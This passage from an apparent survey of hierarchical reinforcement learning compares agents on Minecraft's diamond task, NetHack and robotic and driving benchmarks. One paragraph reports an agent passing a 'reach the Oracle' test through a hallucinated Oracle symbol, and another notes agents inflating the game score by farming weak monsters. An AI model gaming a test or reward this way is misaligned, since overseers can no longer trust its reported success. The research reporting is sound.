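| Goal | HERAKLES | FeUdal Networks | POAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood (trained) | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
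| Collect four pieces of wood (new) | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Make wooden pickaxe (trained) | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Make wooden sword (new) | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

POAD could collect one piece of wood but usually failed to do it four times in a row, while HERAKLES's success rate did not drop. The sword results are less informative about the other two agents because they had hardly learned to make the pickaxe.

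Making the sword also requires no new skill. The agent needs a table and wood, as it does for the pickaxe. Only the last primitive action differs, and the high-level policy could already choose it. Carta and colleagues supplied the goals and rewards, and they list the resources needed to retrain the low-level policy on all its earlier skills as a remaining problem.

### More objects than in training

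*Hierarchical Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (Haramati, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that plans with pictures of objects instead of named subtasks. A simulated robot arm learned from recordings, as in the work of Park and colleagues, to move cubes to target positions. It also chose among proposed subgoals by their estimated value.

The high-level policy is a diffusion model, a network that produces an output by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. It proposes several states that the arm might reach soon. The agent discards those it estimates to be out of reach, heads for the remaining one closest to the final goal, and chooses again after a fixed number of steps.

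Both levels represent the scene as separate objects, so the proposed subgoals tend to be factored, changing only one or two objects. On the main cube task, they moved 1.36 of the three cubes on average, compared with 2.96 for subgoals from a network trained by regression, which tends to average over possible futures. Moving one cube is easier than moving three at once, and some averaged scenes can't physically occur.

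Haramati and colleagues trained agents on three cubes and tested them on one to six without further training. The flat agent in this table uses the same low-level policy without subgoals. The figures are success rates for agents that knew the cubes' exact positions.

| Cubes | With factored subgoals | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 92.3% |
| 2 | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 (trained) | 82.5% | 51.5% |
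| 4 | 65.3% | 31.8% |
| 5 | 49.0% | 19.3% |
| 6 | 25.7% | 10.5% |

Subgoals helped at every length, but success still fell quickly as the number of cubes grew. If each cube were an independent subtask with the same reliability as in training, the method would succeed with six cubes about 68% of the time (0.825 squared). The actual rate was 25.7%, so the additional cubes must also have made individual subtasks harder or led to worse subgoal choices. With camera images, the method succeeded 64.3% of the time with three cubes and 9.5% with six.

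### Recombining skills and acquiring a missing one

In the combination lock, recombining known subtasks takes far fewer attempts than learning a new one, because the agent searches over the order of a few subtasks instead of over sequences of primitive actions. An agent that has mastered the lock's four stretches but doesn't know their order needs to try at most 24 orders. If it hasn't mastered one of the stretches, it also has to find that stretch by trying actions at random, and the number of attempts it needs doubles with every step in the stretch.

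In *On the Benefits of Pixel-Based Hierarchical Policies for Task Generalization*, Cristea-Platon, Mazoure and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot to walk to a green ball in a small square room, then placed it in an S-shaped maze. The hierarchical agent reached the ball in 60% of attempts and the flat one in none. The maze had corners the robot had never seen, but getting round them only required walking and turning, which it could already do. When the agents trained further on a new task, updating only the high-level policy took less experience than updating both levels.

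A change in the rules can require either kind of learning. Lorang, Horvath and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting to the “Open World”*, compared the two in a driving simulator. Their agent uses a symbolic planner, a program that searches using written facts and rules instead of a trained network. The planner produces a list of operations such as following a lane, turning left or changing lanes, and each operation has one or more learned policies. If an operation doesn't have its expected effect, the agent tries its other policies for that operation. If these fail too, it starts learning.

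What it learns depends on how much has changed:

- If only one operation fails, the agent treats the change as local and learns a new skill whose actions are existing operations. A parked car in the lane makes "follow lane" fail, for example, but the agent can get past it by changing lanes and changing back.
- If every operation fails, the agent treats the change as global and learns new steering and speed control for each operation. Black ice is an example, because it alters how the car responds to every command.

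Lorang and colleagues introduced six changes one after another: a flat tyre, black ice, a flat tyre with rain, parked cars, parked cars with black ice, and parked cars with mist. When parked cars and black ice first appeared together, the agent completed 58% of its journeys without any training on the combination. That was about three times the rate of RapidLearn, an earlier method that also combines planning with learning, and 20 times that of a non-hierarchical agent. The agent had already learned to drive on ice and to pass parked cars, so it only had to combine the two.

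For local changes, the agent had a budget of 700,000 training steps and needed about 14 times fewer steps than RapidLearn. However, each of its high-level steps ran the simulator for ten steps, so it needed only about 1.4 times less driving experience. The hierarchy gave no such advantage for global changes, where the agent had to learn new control policies, just as RapidLearn did, with a budget of 2 million training steps per change.

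After training, RapidLearn did slightly better than the hierarchical agent on parked cars with mist. Lorang and colleagues attribute this to the limits of building a skill from existing controls, which is another case of the expressiveness gap. RapidLearn could refine its steering for the mist, while the hierarchical agent could only recombine the controls it already had.

The method also has to identify which kind of change it faces. Lorang and colleagues classify a change as global if several operations fail, and they acknowledge that real changes may not divide so neatly. A more serious difficulty is that the agent trained in a simulator that already contained the ice and the parked cars, while a real robot's simulator may not include a change that nobody foresaw. Lorang and colleagues suggest that the robot could model part of the change, practise in simulation and finish learning in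 the real world with a few trials, but they didn't test this.

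## The Minecraft diamond: hierarchical and flat learners compared

Sohn and colleagues based the recipes in their Mining grid world on Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up blocks and craft them into tools. The game itself is much harder for an agent, which sees a 3D world through a first-person camera and starts without any skills. Since 2019, researchers have compared hierarchical and flat agents on one task in the game, obtaining a diamond.

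### From wood to diamond

A player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world. Mining a diamond takes an iron pickaxe, which the player can craft only after making wooden and stone tools. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that experienced players take 20 minutes on average, which is a horizon of 24,000 actions at 20 actions a second.

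MineRL, a yearly competition on this task from 2019 to 2021, divided the chain into 12 milestones. The agent earned a reward the first time it obtained each item in an episode.

| Milestone | What it needs | Reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | A tree | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | Log | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | Planks | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | Planks | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | Planks, sticks, table | 8 | 19 |
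| Stone | Wooden pickaxe | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | Stone, table | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | Stone, sticks, table | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | Stone pickaxe | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | Iron ore, furnace, fuel | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | Iron ingots, sticks, table | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | Iron pickaxe | 1,024 | 1,571 |

An episode lasted at most 18,000 steps, or 15 minutes, so an agent had to be faster than a typical experienced player.

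The proposal for the first contest, *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019), described the task as requiring long-term planning, hierarchical control and efficient exploration. The milestones are natural subtasks with clear endings, and some of the work repeats because every pickaxe needs sticks.

Milestone rewards also matter for a flat agent. Two of the agents described below use a discount factor of 0.997, which gives a reward 24,000 steps away a weight of about 5 × 10⁻³². With that discount factor, an agent rewarded only for the diamond would learn almost nothing from finding one by luck.

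Even with these rewards, some milestones depend on a rare action. To make a wooden pickaxe, the agent must craft a table, place it, look at it and then choose the right crafting action. It needs to do this only once per episode, so it sees few examples. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*, give this as one reason diamonds took so long to appear in the contest. The others are the strict limit on experience and the slow simulator.

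### The MineRL competitions

The main contest let each agent play for 8 million steps, about 110 hours, and supplied 60 million frames of recorded human play. Few of the recordings showed the whole task. *SEIHAI* (2021), which describes a 2020 entry, reports 211 that did. The finalists submitted their training code, and the organisers trained each agent from scratch in a version of the game that the teams hadn't seen. From 2020, the organisers also converted actions and inventories into lists of 64 numbers with no readable meaning. This stopped teams from writing rules such as "after three logs, make planks", which the contest banned.

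Teams could also use the rewards to find the subtasks. Each milestone adds its own reward, so the running total shows how far a recording has got. At a total of 11, the player has logs, planks, sticks and a crafting table, and the frames before the next reward show how to make a wooden pickaxe. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team HelloWorld, which built SEIHAI, cut episodes into stages this way. The team trained one low-level policy for each of five stages, using whichever learning algorithm worked best for that stage. A high-level policy chose among them at every step.

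| Contest | Best hierarchical entry | Best entry with a single policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | CDS, 61.61 | UEFDRL, 17.90 |
| 2020 | HelloWorld, 39.55 | michal_opanowicz, 13.29 |
| 2021, research track | X3, 76.97 | WinOrGoHome, 22.97 |
| 2021, introductory track | X3, 442.38 | WinOrGoHome, 645.55 |

The scores are average rewards per episode. The 2020 row leaves out a team that scored 72.51, because the organisers later disqualified it for breaking the rules. In 2019, the top four agents were all hierarchical (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020, *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*). The second-placed team trained its hierarchy entirely on human recordings.

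No agent obtained a diamond under the main rules. The 2019 winner came within one or two milestones of it in its best episode. X3's average score of 77 is less than the 99 points an agent would earn by making a stone pickaxe in every episode.

Hierarchical entries won under these rules every year, but the teams' methods differed in other ways. X3 also trained its network to represent the effects of actions, imitated its own successful attempts and combined several imitation policies. JBR_HSE, another hierarchical team in 2021, divided the recordings into segments of equal duration instead of splitting them at milestones. It scored 10.33, below two entries that trained a single network by imitation. The team explained that longer segments produced better options but left its high-level policy with less training. Guss and colleagues acknowledge that participants' knowledge of Minecraft's mechanics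 influenced their choice of hierarchical methods.

The introductory track of 2021 allowed unlimited training time and handwritten rules. WinOrGoHome won it with a single policy, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning without a hierarchy. The team designed 20 useful actions by hand, blocked some when they made no sense, and wrote more detailed rewards to reflect how items depend on one another. The agent trained on 2.5 billion frames, more than 300 times the main contest's limit, and found a diamond in 21 of 100 episodes. X3 entered a handwritten program that decided what to do at each stage and used a learned policy only for chopping trees. It found a diamond in about 10% of its runs.

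These were the first diamonds in any MineRL contest. Kanervisto and colleagues point out that crafting is hard to learn because it is rare, but a single if-then rule can handle it. Finding and chopping a tree is hard to program, but reinforcement learning does it better.

### Video PreTraining and DreamerV3

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes an agent that learned from a much larger supply of human play. OpenAI paid players to record about 2,500 hours of their screens along with their keyboard and mouse inputs, and used the recordings to train a network that works out which keys a player pressed in a video. About $2,000 worth of recordings would have been enough to train this network. OpenAI then used it to label 270,000 hours of web videos, and a single policy learned to imitate the labelled videos.

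Hafner and colleagues later tested the better of VPT's two policies trained by imitation alone. In hour-long episodes, it made sticks 53% of the time and never made a wooden pickaxe. OpenAI had continued training with reinforcement learning for 194,000 hours of game time, using 720 graphics processors for nine days, and the resulting agent obtained diamonds and diamond pickaxes.

The imitation policy helped by making exploration more productive, as hierarchy did for the simulated ant. An agent that explores by varying human-like behaviour still chops trees and digs tunnels, while one that presses random keys rarely finishes anything.

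DreamerV3 used no human data. In Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the agent trains three networks while it plays:

- The world model predicts what will follow each action, including the reward.
- The critic estimates the value of the predicted states.
- The actor chooses actions that lead to states with high values.

The actor and critic train on sequences that the world model generates. Each sequence lasts 16 steps, less than a second of play, so the agent relies on the critic's estimates of later rewards.

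Every DreamerV3 agent that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) trained on Minecraft found a diamond within 100 million steps, about 1,400 hours of play. Training took nine days on one graphics processor. Several other strong learning algorithms got as far as the iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, as published in *Nature* in April 2025, describes DreamerV3 as the first algorithm known to its authors to collect diamonds from scratch without human data or a curriculum (a planned series of easier tasks). WinOrGoHome had found diamonds four years earlier, but with handmade actions and rewards.

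The DreamerV3 result counts how many training runs ever produced a diamond. It doesn't give the probability that a trained agent finds one in a given episode, so it can't be compared with WinOrGoHome's 21 in 100.

### Dreamer 4 and its list of subtasks

Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap presented in September 2025, trains only on the recordings that OpenAI paid for, without playing the game. It uses the same mouse and keyboard controls as a human player.

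Training has three phases. In the first, the world model learns to predict video and the effects of actions. In the second, the network receives 20 task labels, such as "mine log", "craft stick" and "place furnace". It learns to imitate what players did while pursuing each task and to predict when the task's reward will arrive. In the third, the policy improves by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

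When the agent plays, it works through a fixed list of 25 entries, one at a time, each with a label and a number of repetitions. The list starts with 10 logs, 20 planks and a crafting table, and ends with mining diamonds without limit.

Hafner and colleagues also trained versions without the labels, so we can measure how much the list helps. The figures are percentages of 1,000 hour-long episodes in random worlds.

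| Milestone | Imitation, no labels | Imitation with labels | Labels and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden pickaxe | 77.3 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 38.4 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ingot | 1.2 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.1 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

All three versions used the pretrained world model. With the labels and the list, the success rate for making an iron pickaxe rose from 0.1% to 16.9%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 29.0%, and only the version trained with it found diamonds. An imitation policy built on Gemma 3, Google's general model trained on images and text, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes and found no diamonds.

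The last milestone was by far the least reliable. Only about one in 41 episodes that produced an iron pickaxe also produced a diamond. The list helps little here because a single entry covers a long search underground. The agent's memory also lasts only 9.6 seconds, too short to keep track of the tunnels it has already explored. Hafner and colleagues suggest long-term memory for future work. When the agent found a diamond, it took 20.7 minutes on average, about as long as an experienced player takes.

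The main agents differ so much in data and controls that their results don't form a ranking.

| Agent | Human play available | Own play in training | Controls | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X3, research track, 2021 | About 830 hours | 110 hours | Encoded as numbers | None |
| WinOrGoHome, introductory track, 2021 | – | About 35,000 hours | 20 handmade actions | 21 of 100 episodes |
| VPT, 2022 | 2,500 hours recorded, 270,000 hours of web video | 194,000 hours | Keyboard and mouse | Found diamonds and made diamond pickaxes |
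| DreamerV3, 2023 | None | 1,400 hours | Keyboard and camera, with ready-made crafting actions | Every training run found at least one |
| Dreamer 4, 2025 | 2,500 hours | None | Keyboard and mouse | 0.7% of 1,000 episodes |

### How flat are the flat agents?

VPT, DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 have no trained high-level policy, but each learned from a signal that already contained the subtasks.

DreamerV3 received the subtasks through its reward. It is flat in the strict sense, because it has a single policy that is never told what to do next. But it earned rewards for the 12 items on the way to the diamond, much as the agent in the combination lock earned one for each stretch. These rewards were not enough on their own, since other algorithms that received them stopped at the iron pickaxe.

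DreamerV3's controls also made the task easier. It crafts an item with a single action, while VPT and Dreamer 4 have to open a menu and move items with the mouse. The researchers changed how blocks break, because an agent that picks its actions partly at random rarely holds a key down long enough. X3's introductory entry simplified the controls further, with actions such as attacking until the inventory changes or time runs out. That action has its own policy and stopping condition, so it is a handwritten option.

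VPT learned from videos of people who already knew the recipes. The videos show the subtasks in a workable order but don't mark where one ends and the next begins.

Dreamer 4 is the hardest to call flat because it has two levels when it plays. Its network is a goal-conditioned policy, and the list acts as the high-level policy by giving it a sequence of nearer goals. But the list is fixed, so if the agent loses its stone pickaxe while looking for iron, no later entry sends it back to make another. Hafner and colleagues name automatic goal discovery for long tasks as one direction for future work.

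The hierarchical MineRL entries had the same information, since they used reward totals to find their subtasks. Results from the contests and the later agents therefore compare ways of using a known list of subtasks and provide little evidence about agents that must discover the list.

A 2023 workshop paper, *Does Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Outperform Standard Reinforcement Learning in Goal-Oriented Environments?*, used a two-dimensional version of Minecraft with adjustable difficulty to compare standard methods with hierarchical ones that form their own subtasks. Without prior knowledge, predefined subgoals and well-shaped rewards, the hierarchical methods did not outperform all the standard ones.

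The paper suggests that one possible reason is a mismatch between how automatic methods build subtasks and how the task divides. The methods work from the bottom up, grouping actions into longer behaviours, while the task divides from the top down, starting with the goal and working back through what it requires. For example, an agent might learn a useful option for crossing a forest, while the recipe calls for an option that ends when the agent holds enough planks. Bottlenecks in the four-rooms grid are places, which an agent can find from its movements, but many of the important bottlenecks in a crafting task are inventory states.

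### Which changes the diamond task tests

The diamond task mainly tests whether an agent can handle new layouts. Every episode takes place in a different world, so an agent can't memorise a route to a tree or an iron deposit. Across 1,000 such worlds, Dreamer 4 completed the early subtasks reliably.

The diamond task doesn't test whether agents can combine known subtasks in new ways, because the recipes and their order never change. An agent could learn the whole chain as one routine and still get the maximum score. The task also doesn't test whether agents can handle longer tasks, since the diamond is always the last milestone. Nor does it test subtasks they haven't trained on, since they can practise or watch every milestone during training.

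The MineRL finals used altered textures, actions and game dynamics, and the organisers trained every agent in the altered game before scoring it. The results therefore show whether a training method works in more than one version of Minecraft, not how a trained agent reacts when the rules change.

Hafner and colleagues ran one experiment closer to an unforeseen setting, but it tested Dreamer 4's world model instead of its policy. Minecraft has two other regions, the Nether and the End, whose landscapes and blocks look very different from the main world's. The researchers trained a model on videos from all three regions but supplied players' actions only for the main world. In the other two, the model's accuracy improved about three-quarters as much as it would have with actions for all three regions. However, the model had watched videos of both regions, and predicting the next frames is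 easier than playing there.

Later Minecraft agents often use a language model as a planner, which lets them pursue goals with different recipes. Cheng and Chen (2026) argue in *WISE* that the low-level policy is often the bottleneck in such agents. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) report in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* that four language-model agents completed the game that year by defeating the Ender Dragon. The agents controlled their players by writing programs instead of using a keyboard and mouse.

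## NetHack: hierarchies trained for billions of steps

The diamond task rewards the same twelve items in the same order every episode, but NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, has no such fixed sequence, and one bad decision can end a game that has lasted for hours. NetHack also runs so fast that researchers can train agents on tens of billions of steps, thousands of times as many as HIRO had with the ant. Researchers can therefore use it to test whether a second level of hierarchy still helps when experience is plentiful.

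### The dungeon and its score

NetHack generates a new dungeon for each game and draws it in text characters. The player has to find the staircases that connect the levels while fighting monsters, collecting equipment and looking for food. There are hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects. Death is permanent, so a player whose character dies has to start a new game.

To win NetHack, according to Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, a player must go to the bottom of the dungeon, take the Amulet of Yendor from a high priest and carry it back to the top. The player then travels through several other worlds, called planes, to offer the Amulet at the altar of their character's god. Players call this ascending. Winning games often last between 10,000 and 100,000 steps.

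Most research agents never get past the early levels, so researchers measure progress by landmarks there. A staircase on one of levels 2 to 4 leads to the Gnomish Mines, a side branch that contains a settlement called Minetown. The Oracle lives at Delphi, on one of levels 5 to 9 of the main branch. One level below the Oracle, a staircase leads up to another branch, Sokoban. An agent that only goes down will miss Sokoban, and it will also miss the Mines if it finds the main staircase first.

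Most earlier work trained agents to maximise the game's own score, which is a poor guide to progress. Matthews and colleagues point out that an agent can raise it without limit by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters as they appear. In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) tested several agents that had learned to score highly. These agents rarely reached the landmarks or traded with shopkeepers, and the same was true of an agent that had learned by imitating experts.

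Matthews and colleagues instead use a scout reward, which the agent earns by revealing new parts of the map. The map is finite, so an agent that keeps increasing this reward must eventually reach the last level.

An agent can also pass a test for reaching a landmark without getting there. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent trained with Motif, a method that turns a language model's judgement of what looks like progress into a reward. The agent succeeded 40% of the time on the task of reaching the Oracle, far better than any earlier agent. However, the test checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the character. The character was hallucinating, a condition in which the game draws creatures with the wrong symbols, and the test counted a false Oracle as the real one.

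### One network for both levels

Until recently, hierarchical agents were too slow to train for billions of steps. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) measured how many NetHack steps each method could process per second on the same hardware.

| Method | Hierarchical | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| HIRO | Yes | 55 |
| Option-critic | Yes | 75 |
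| RLlib's hierarchical training | Yes | 780 |
| Multiple Option-Critic | Yes | 1,200 |
| Scalable Option Learning (SOL) | Yes | 43,000 |
| APPO | No | 50,000 |

At these speeds, training for 30 billion steps would take about 17 years with HIRO and more than nine months with Multiple Option-Critic, the fastest of the older hierarchical methods.

Flat agents are fast because a graphics processor can do the same calculation for thousands of games at once. Hierarchy makes this harder because different games need different policies and rewards at the same moment. One game may be running an option for fighting and another an option for healing, while a third waits for the high-level policy to choose.

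SOL restores the uniformity in five steps:

1. A single network represents every policy. It receives the state of the game and a label for the policy that is active, and it outputs probabilities for game actions, for options and for option lengths. The program uses only the outputs that the active policy needs.
2. When the high-level policy is active, it picks an option and a length of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 steps. The game doesn't advance during this choice.
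3. The option plays for that number of steps, unless the episode ends first, and earns its own option reward at each step.
4. The high-level policy earns the sum of the task rewards over the same steps. The program fills in this number afterwards, because it depends on what the option did.
5. One pass backwards through the recorded steps computes the results for all the policies together, using the labels to credit each reward to the right policy.

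The extra outputs and labels make the network only 3% larger than the flat agent's, so size can't explain any difference in their results.

The calculation in the fifth step needs care, because each option learns as if it would stay in control for the rest of the game, while in practice another option soon takes over. If option ω has K steps left, SOL estimates its value as

V(s₀) ≈ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴷ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᴷ V̂(sₖ)

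where the rewards r are ω's own option rewards and V̂ is the network's current estimate of what ω would earn if it carried on from state sₖ. Suppose a healing option recovers 3 points of health and a fighting option then loses 10. The healing option's total stops at the hand-off and adds the health it could expect to gain by continuing, so the fight doesn't count against it.

This reduces the non-stationarity seen in HIRO, because other policies can affect what an option learns only by changing the states in which it starts. The drawback is that no option is rewarded for preparing for the next one. Each is optimal only for its own objective, like the subtasks in MAXQ.

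Henaff and colleagues also did not see SOL's options collapse to single steps in practice, a problem that Bacon and colleagues had to prevent with a margin. Running an option once for 64 steps earns the high-level policy about the same reward as running it twice for 32. SOL gives its policies a small bonus for keeping their choices varied, so the high-level policy has no incentive to settle on the shortest of several equally good lengths. It learned to use different lengths for different tasks and options.

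### Separating hierarchy from option rewards

For most of their experiments, Henaff and colleagues wrote the option rewards by hand. An agent that beats a flat one under these conditions might owe its success to the extra information and not to its two levels. They therefore compared four agents:

- a flat agent with only the task reward;
- a flat agent with the task reward plus the option rewards, in fixed proportions that the researchers tuned;
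- a hierarchical agent with only the task reward, built on SOL's fast design and an earlier method called HiPPO;
- SOL, with both the hierarchy and the option rewards.

| Test | Option rewards | The three other agents | SOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZombieHorde | Score, health | Level off at about 5 kills | Many more kills, still improving |
| TreasureDash | Reaching the stairs, gold | 20 to 23 points | Close to the maximum of 28 |
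| G-maze | Speed in each of four directions, task reward | 0% success | About 70% success |
| NetHack | Score, health | Similar scores | A higher score, still rising after 30 billion steps |

ZombieHorde is a small room built from NetHack's parts, with too many zombies to fight at once and a temple that they can't enter. The agent earns points for kills and has to retreat to the temple when its health is low. Health returns at about one point every ten steps, so a full recovery can take more than 100 steps without any reward. Henaff and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so a kill that far in the future counts for much less, and the agent still has to learn that waiting made it possible.

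In TreasureDash, the agent has 40 steps in a hallway. Each piece of gold is worth 1 point, and taking the stairs is worth 20 but ends the episode. Collecting only gold earns 20 points, and so does going straight to the stairs. The best plan is to collect eight pieces and turn back just in time to reach the stairs. Flat agents settled on one of these two simple plans or took three pieces on the way out, and more training didn't change this.

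In both tests, the fixed blend of rewards fails because no single weighting is right both before and after a retreat. Fighting reduces health, so a reward for health discourages fighting, but without that reward the agent has little incentive to rest. SOL can switch between the two rewards in the middle of an episode.

The G-maze tests a different kind of control, moving a point through a maze shaped like the letter G. The agent earns reward for getting closer to the goal, but the goal is behind a wall near the start, so the agent must first go a long way in the wrong direction. SOL's success here is less impressive than the other results, because options for moving left, right, up and down nearly supply the solution. The flat baseline is also weak, because the rewards for opposite directions cancel out if a flat agent adds the four direction rewards with equal weights.

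Each run on the full game lasted 30 billion steps, or about two weeks on one graphics processor. Adding the health reward did not help the flat agent, and the hierarchical agent without option rewards finished about level with the flat ones. SOL overtook them all. One of its options gained points while losing health, and the other recovered health while gaining fewer points, as their rewards suggested. Adding Motif's reward to SOL's score option gave the best result, well ahead of a flat agent with Motif's reward. The pattern held when the researchers trained with a Ranger and an Archaeologist instead of the usual Monk.

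The most informative of the four agents has two levels but no option rewards. Despite the same fast training and the same number of options, it did no better than a flat agent in any of these tests. This agrees with the results from option-critic, whose options also had to learn from the task reward alone. Henaff and colleagues conclude that for some problems of this type an agent needs both hierarchy and useful option rewards, because each makes the other effective.

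Option rewards are therefore prior knowledge that a person supplies. Choosing "score" and "health" requires knowing that a good player alternates between fighting and recovering. Henaff and colleagues also tried to learn the rewards with an existing method called DIAYN. An extra network predicts from the game state which option is running, and each option earns more when it is easier to identify, so the options learn to visit different states. One option kept the task reward. In ZombieHorde and TreasureDash, this version learned more slowly than SOL but ended at about the same level, clearly above the flat agent. Henaff and colleagues did not report running it on the full game, and they describe how to learn option rewards in general as an open question.

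With enough training, flat agents solved some problems that had seemed to need hierarchy. They mastered every existing maze in the set Henaff and colleagues took their test from, so Henaff and colleagues had to design a new one, the G-maze, that flat agents could not solve. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) trained a flat agent for 20 billion steps on Craftax, an extended version of Crafter with dungeon levels. Without human data, the agent earned 71% of the maximum reward and reached the sixth level.

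SOL is also unsuitable where experience is hard to collect, as when a robot has to learn in a real kitchen. Henaff and colleagues designed it to use computation efficiently and did not try to limit the number of steps, so it suits games and simulators.

### Mixing five rewards

SOL's results on the full game are measured by the game's score, which Matthews and colleagues criticise as a measure. Their agent, Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces (HBS), uses the scout reward as its task reward instead. They built HBS on SOL's code and kept its fast design, but changed what the high-level policy chooses.

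In SOL, two option rewards make two options. HBS lets the high-level policy give each reward a weight ρ, and the low-level policy then earns

r = ρ₁R₁ + ρ₂R₂ + ρ₃R₃ + ρ₄R₄ + ρ₅R₅

for as many steps as the high-level policy decides. The five rewards are:

| Reward for | Why it can help |
|---|---|
| Revealing new parts of the map | Leads towards deeper levels; also the task reward |
| Going up a level | Allows a retreat or a move to another branch |
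| Better armour | Reduces damage |
| Eating food | Prevents starvation, a common cause of death |
| Gaining experience | Comes mostly from killing monsters |

Each weight takes one of three evenly spaced values, so the high-level policy has 3⁵ = 243 settings to choose from, compared with the five SOL would have. Some settings are redundant, since doubling every weight leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Continuous weights would be more expressive, but they worked less well in training.

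HBS is meant to shrink the expressiveness gap in the regret equation. It also changes what makes a good option reward. In SOL, each reward has to produce sensible play by itself, so a reward only for going up would be useless except for brief periods. In HBS, the same reward can steer the agent towards the stairs while it still explores and fights.

Matthews and colleagues trained HBS, SOL and flat agents for 40 billion steps, with five runs of each. HBS learned more slowly than the others at first, overtook them at around 5 billion steps and finished with the highest reward. It would have ranked last if the comparison had stopped at a billion steps, or at the 10 million usual for the ant. The 2025 overview of the field describes the opposite pattern, in which hierarchical agents learn from less experience but give up some final performance.

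The landmarks show what the extra reward consisted of:

- The plain flat agent entered the Gnomish Mines in fewer than half its games. It probably always took the next staircase down and never returned to a level it had left.
- Flat agents with an extra reward for going up entered the Mines much more often but, like the plain ones, seldom reached the Oracle.
- SOL visited the Oracle often in some runs and rarely in others, because each run tended to settle on one branch.
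- HBS visited both branches often, and it found the Sokoban branch about twice as often as the next best agent.

These visits also show a kind of planning that the flat agents lacked, because an agent that has gone down the wrong branch must climb back up before it can go deeper.

### Foresight or exploration

Researchers often justify hierarchy by saying that the high-level policy can plan further ahead. Matthews and colleagues tested this by changing the discount factor γ in runs of 8 billion steps. Raising γ improved the flat agent's results up to 0.9995, a horizon of about 2,000 steps. Above that, performance collapsed, probably because estimates of such distant rewards are very noisy.

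HBS's advantage does not seem to come from giving the high-level policy a longer horizon. Matthews and colleagues fixed the low-level policy's discount factor (γ) at 0.999 and varied the high-level policy's, which made little difference. Even with a high-level γ close to 0.99, a horizon of about 100 steps, HBS beat the flat agent with a γ of 0.9995. The best high-level γ was roughly equal to the low-level one.

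The test doesn't rule out all benefit from foresight, because the low-level policy still looked about 1,000 steps ahead. The game's controls also let agents extend an action over many turns, much as options do. Unlike most earlier studies, this one gave agents every key, and they learned to type a number before a command to rest for 99 turns at once. A flat agent in ZombieHorde has to choose to wait repeatedly.

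In a second experiment, Matthews and colleagues first rewarded the agents for map exploration and going up, then added rewards for food, armour and experience in that order. Performance generally rose for HBS and fell for SOL. SOL has to learn a separate option for each reward, and an agent that pursues food alone for 128 steps wastes most of them. HBS can give an unhelpful reward a weight of zero or add a little of it to another behaviour.

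They see HBS as an automatic way to tune rewards. Finding the best fixed blend for a flat agent, with three possible weights for each of four extra rewards, would mean testing 81 combinations. At five runs per combination and more than 10 billion steps per run, the search would take over 4 trillion steps and still produce a single blend for the whole game, whereas HBS adjusts the blend as the situation changes.

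Based on this evidence, Matthews and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from better exploration, which also accounted for most of the benefit in the 2019 ablations on the ant. The NetHack evidence is less direct because it only weakens the rival explanation.

### Skills from written descriptions

HBS and SOL learn only to increase the task reward, so getting the agent to visit a shop instead would require retraining its high-level policy. MaestroMotif, an earlier system by Klissarov and colleagues, uses language models to avoid this retraining.

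The researchers first described five skills in words. The Discoverer explores a level, collects items and survives fights. The Descender and the Ascender look for stairs down and up. The Merchant finds shopkeepers and trades with them, and the Worshipper finds altars, where it can check whether items carry a curse. Language models then helped to turn the descriptions into options:

1. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read pairs of moments from recorded games and judged which one fitted the description of a skill better. A network learned an option reward r that agreed with these judgements.
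2. A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote short programs that decide when each skill may start and when it ends.
3. The same model wrote a simple high-level policy for training, from an instruction to alternate between going up and down and to call the Merchant on meeting a shopkeeper.
4. Reinforcement learning trained the five skills together while this program switched between them.

The first step assumes that the model prefers moment 1 to moment 2 with probability

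P(1 preferred to 2) = e^r(1) / (e^r(1) + e^r(2))

If the rewards are equal, the probability is one half, and if the first is higher by 1, it is about 73%. Training adjusts the network's rewards until these probabilities match the judgements as closely as possible. Klissarov and colleagues gave the model a history of how the game had changed over the previous 100 steps.

When a user requests a new task, the language model writes a new program that sequences the skills. Neither the skills nor the program needs further training. The language model does all its planning before the game starts. Klissarov and colleagues compared this agent with agents trained separately on each task, some for several days.

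| Landmark | MaestroMotif, no training on the task | Motif, trained on the task | Flat agent, trained on task reward and score | Language model choosing every key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
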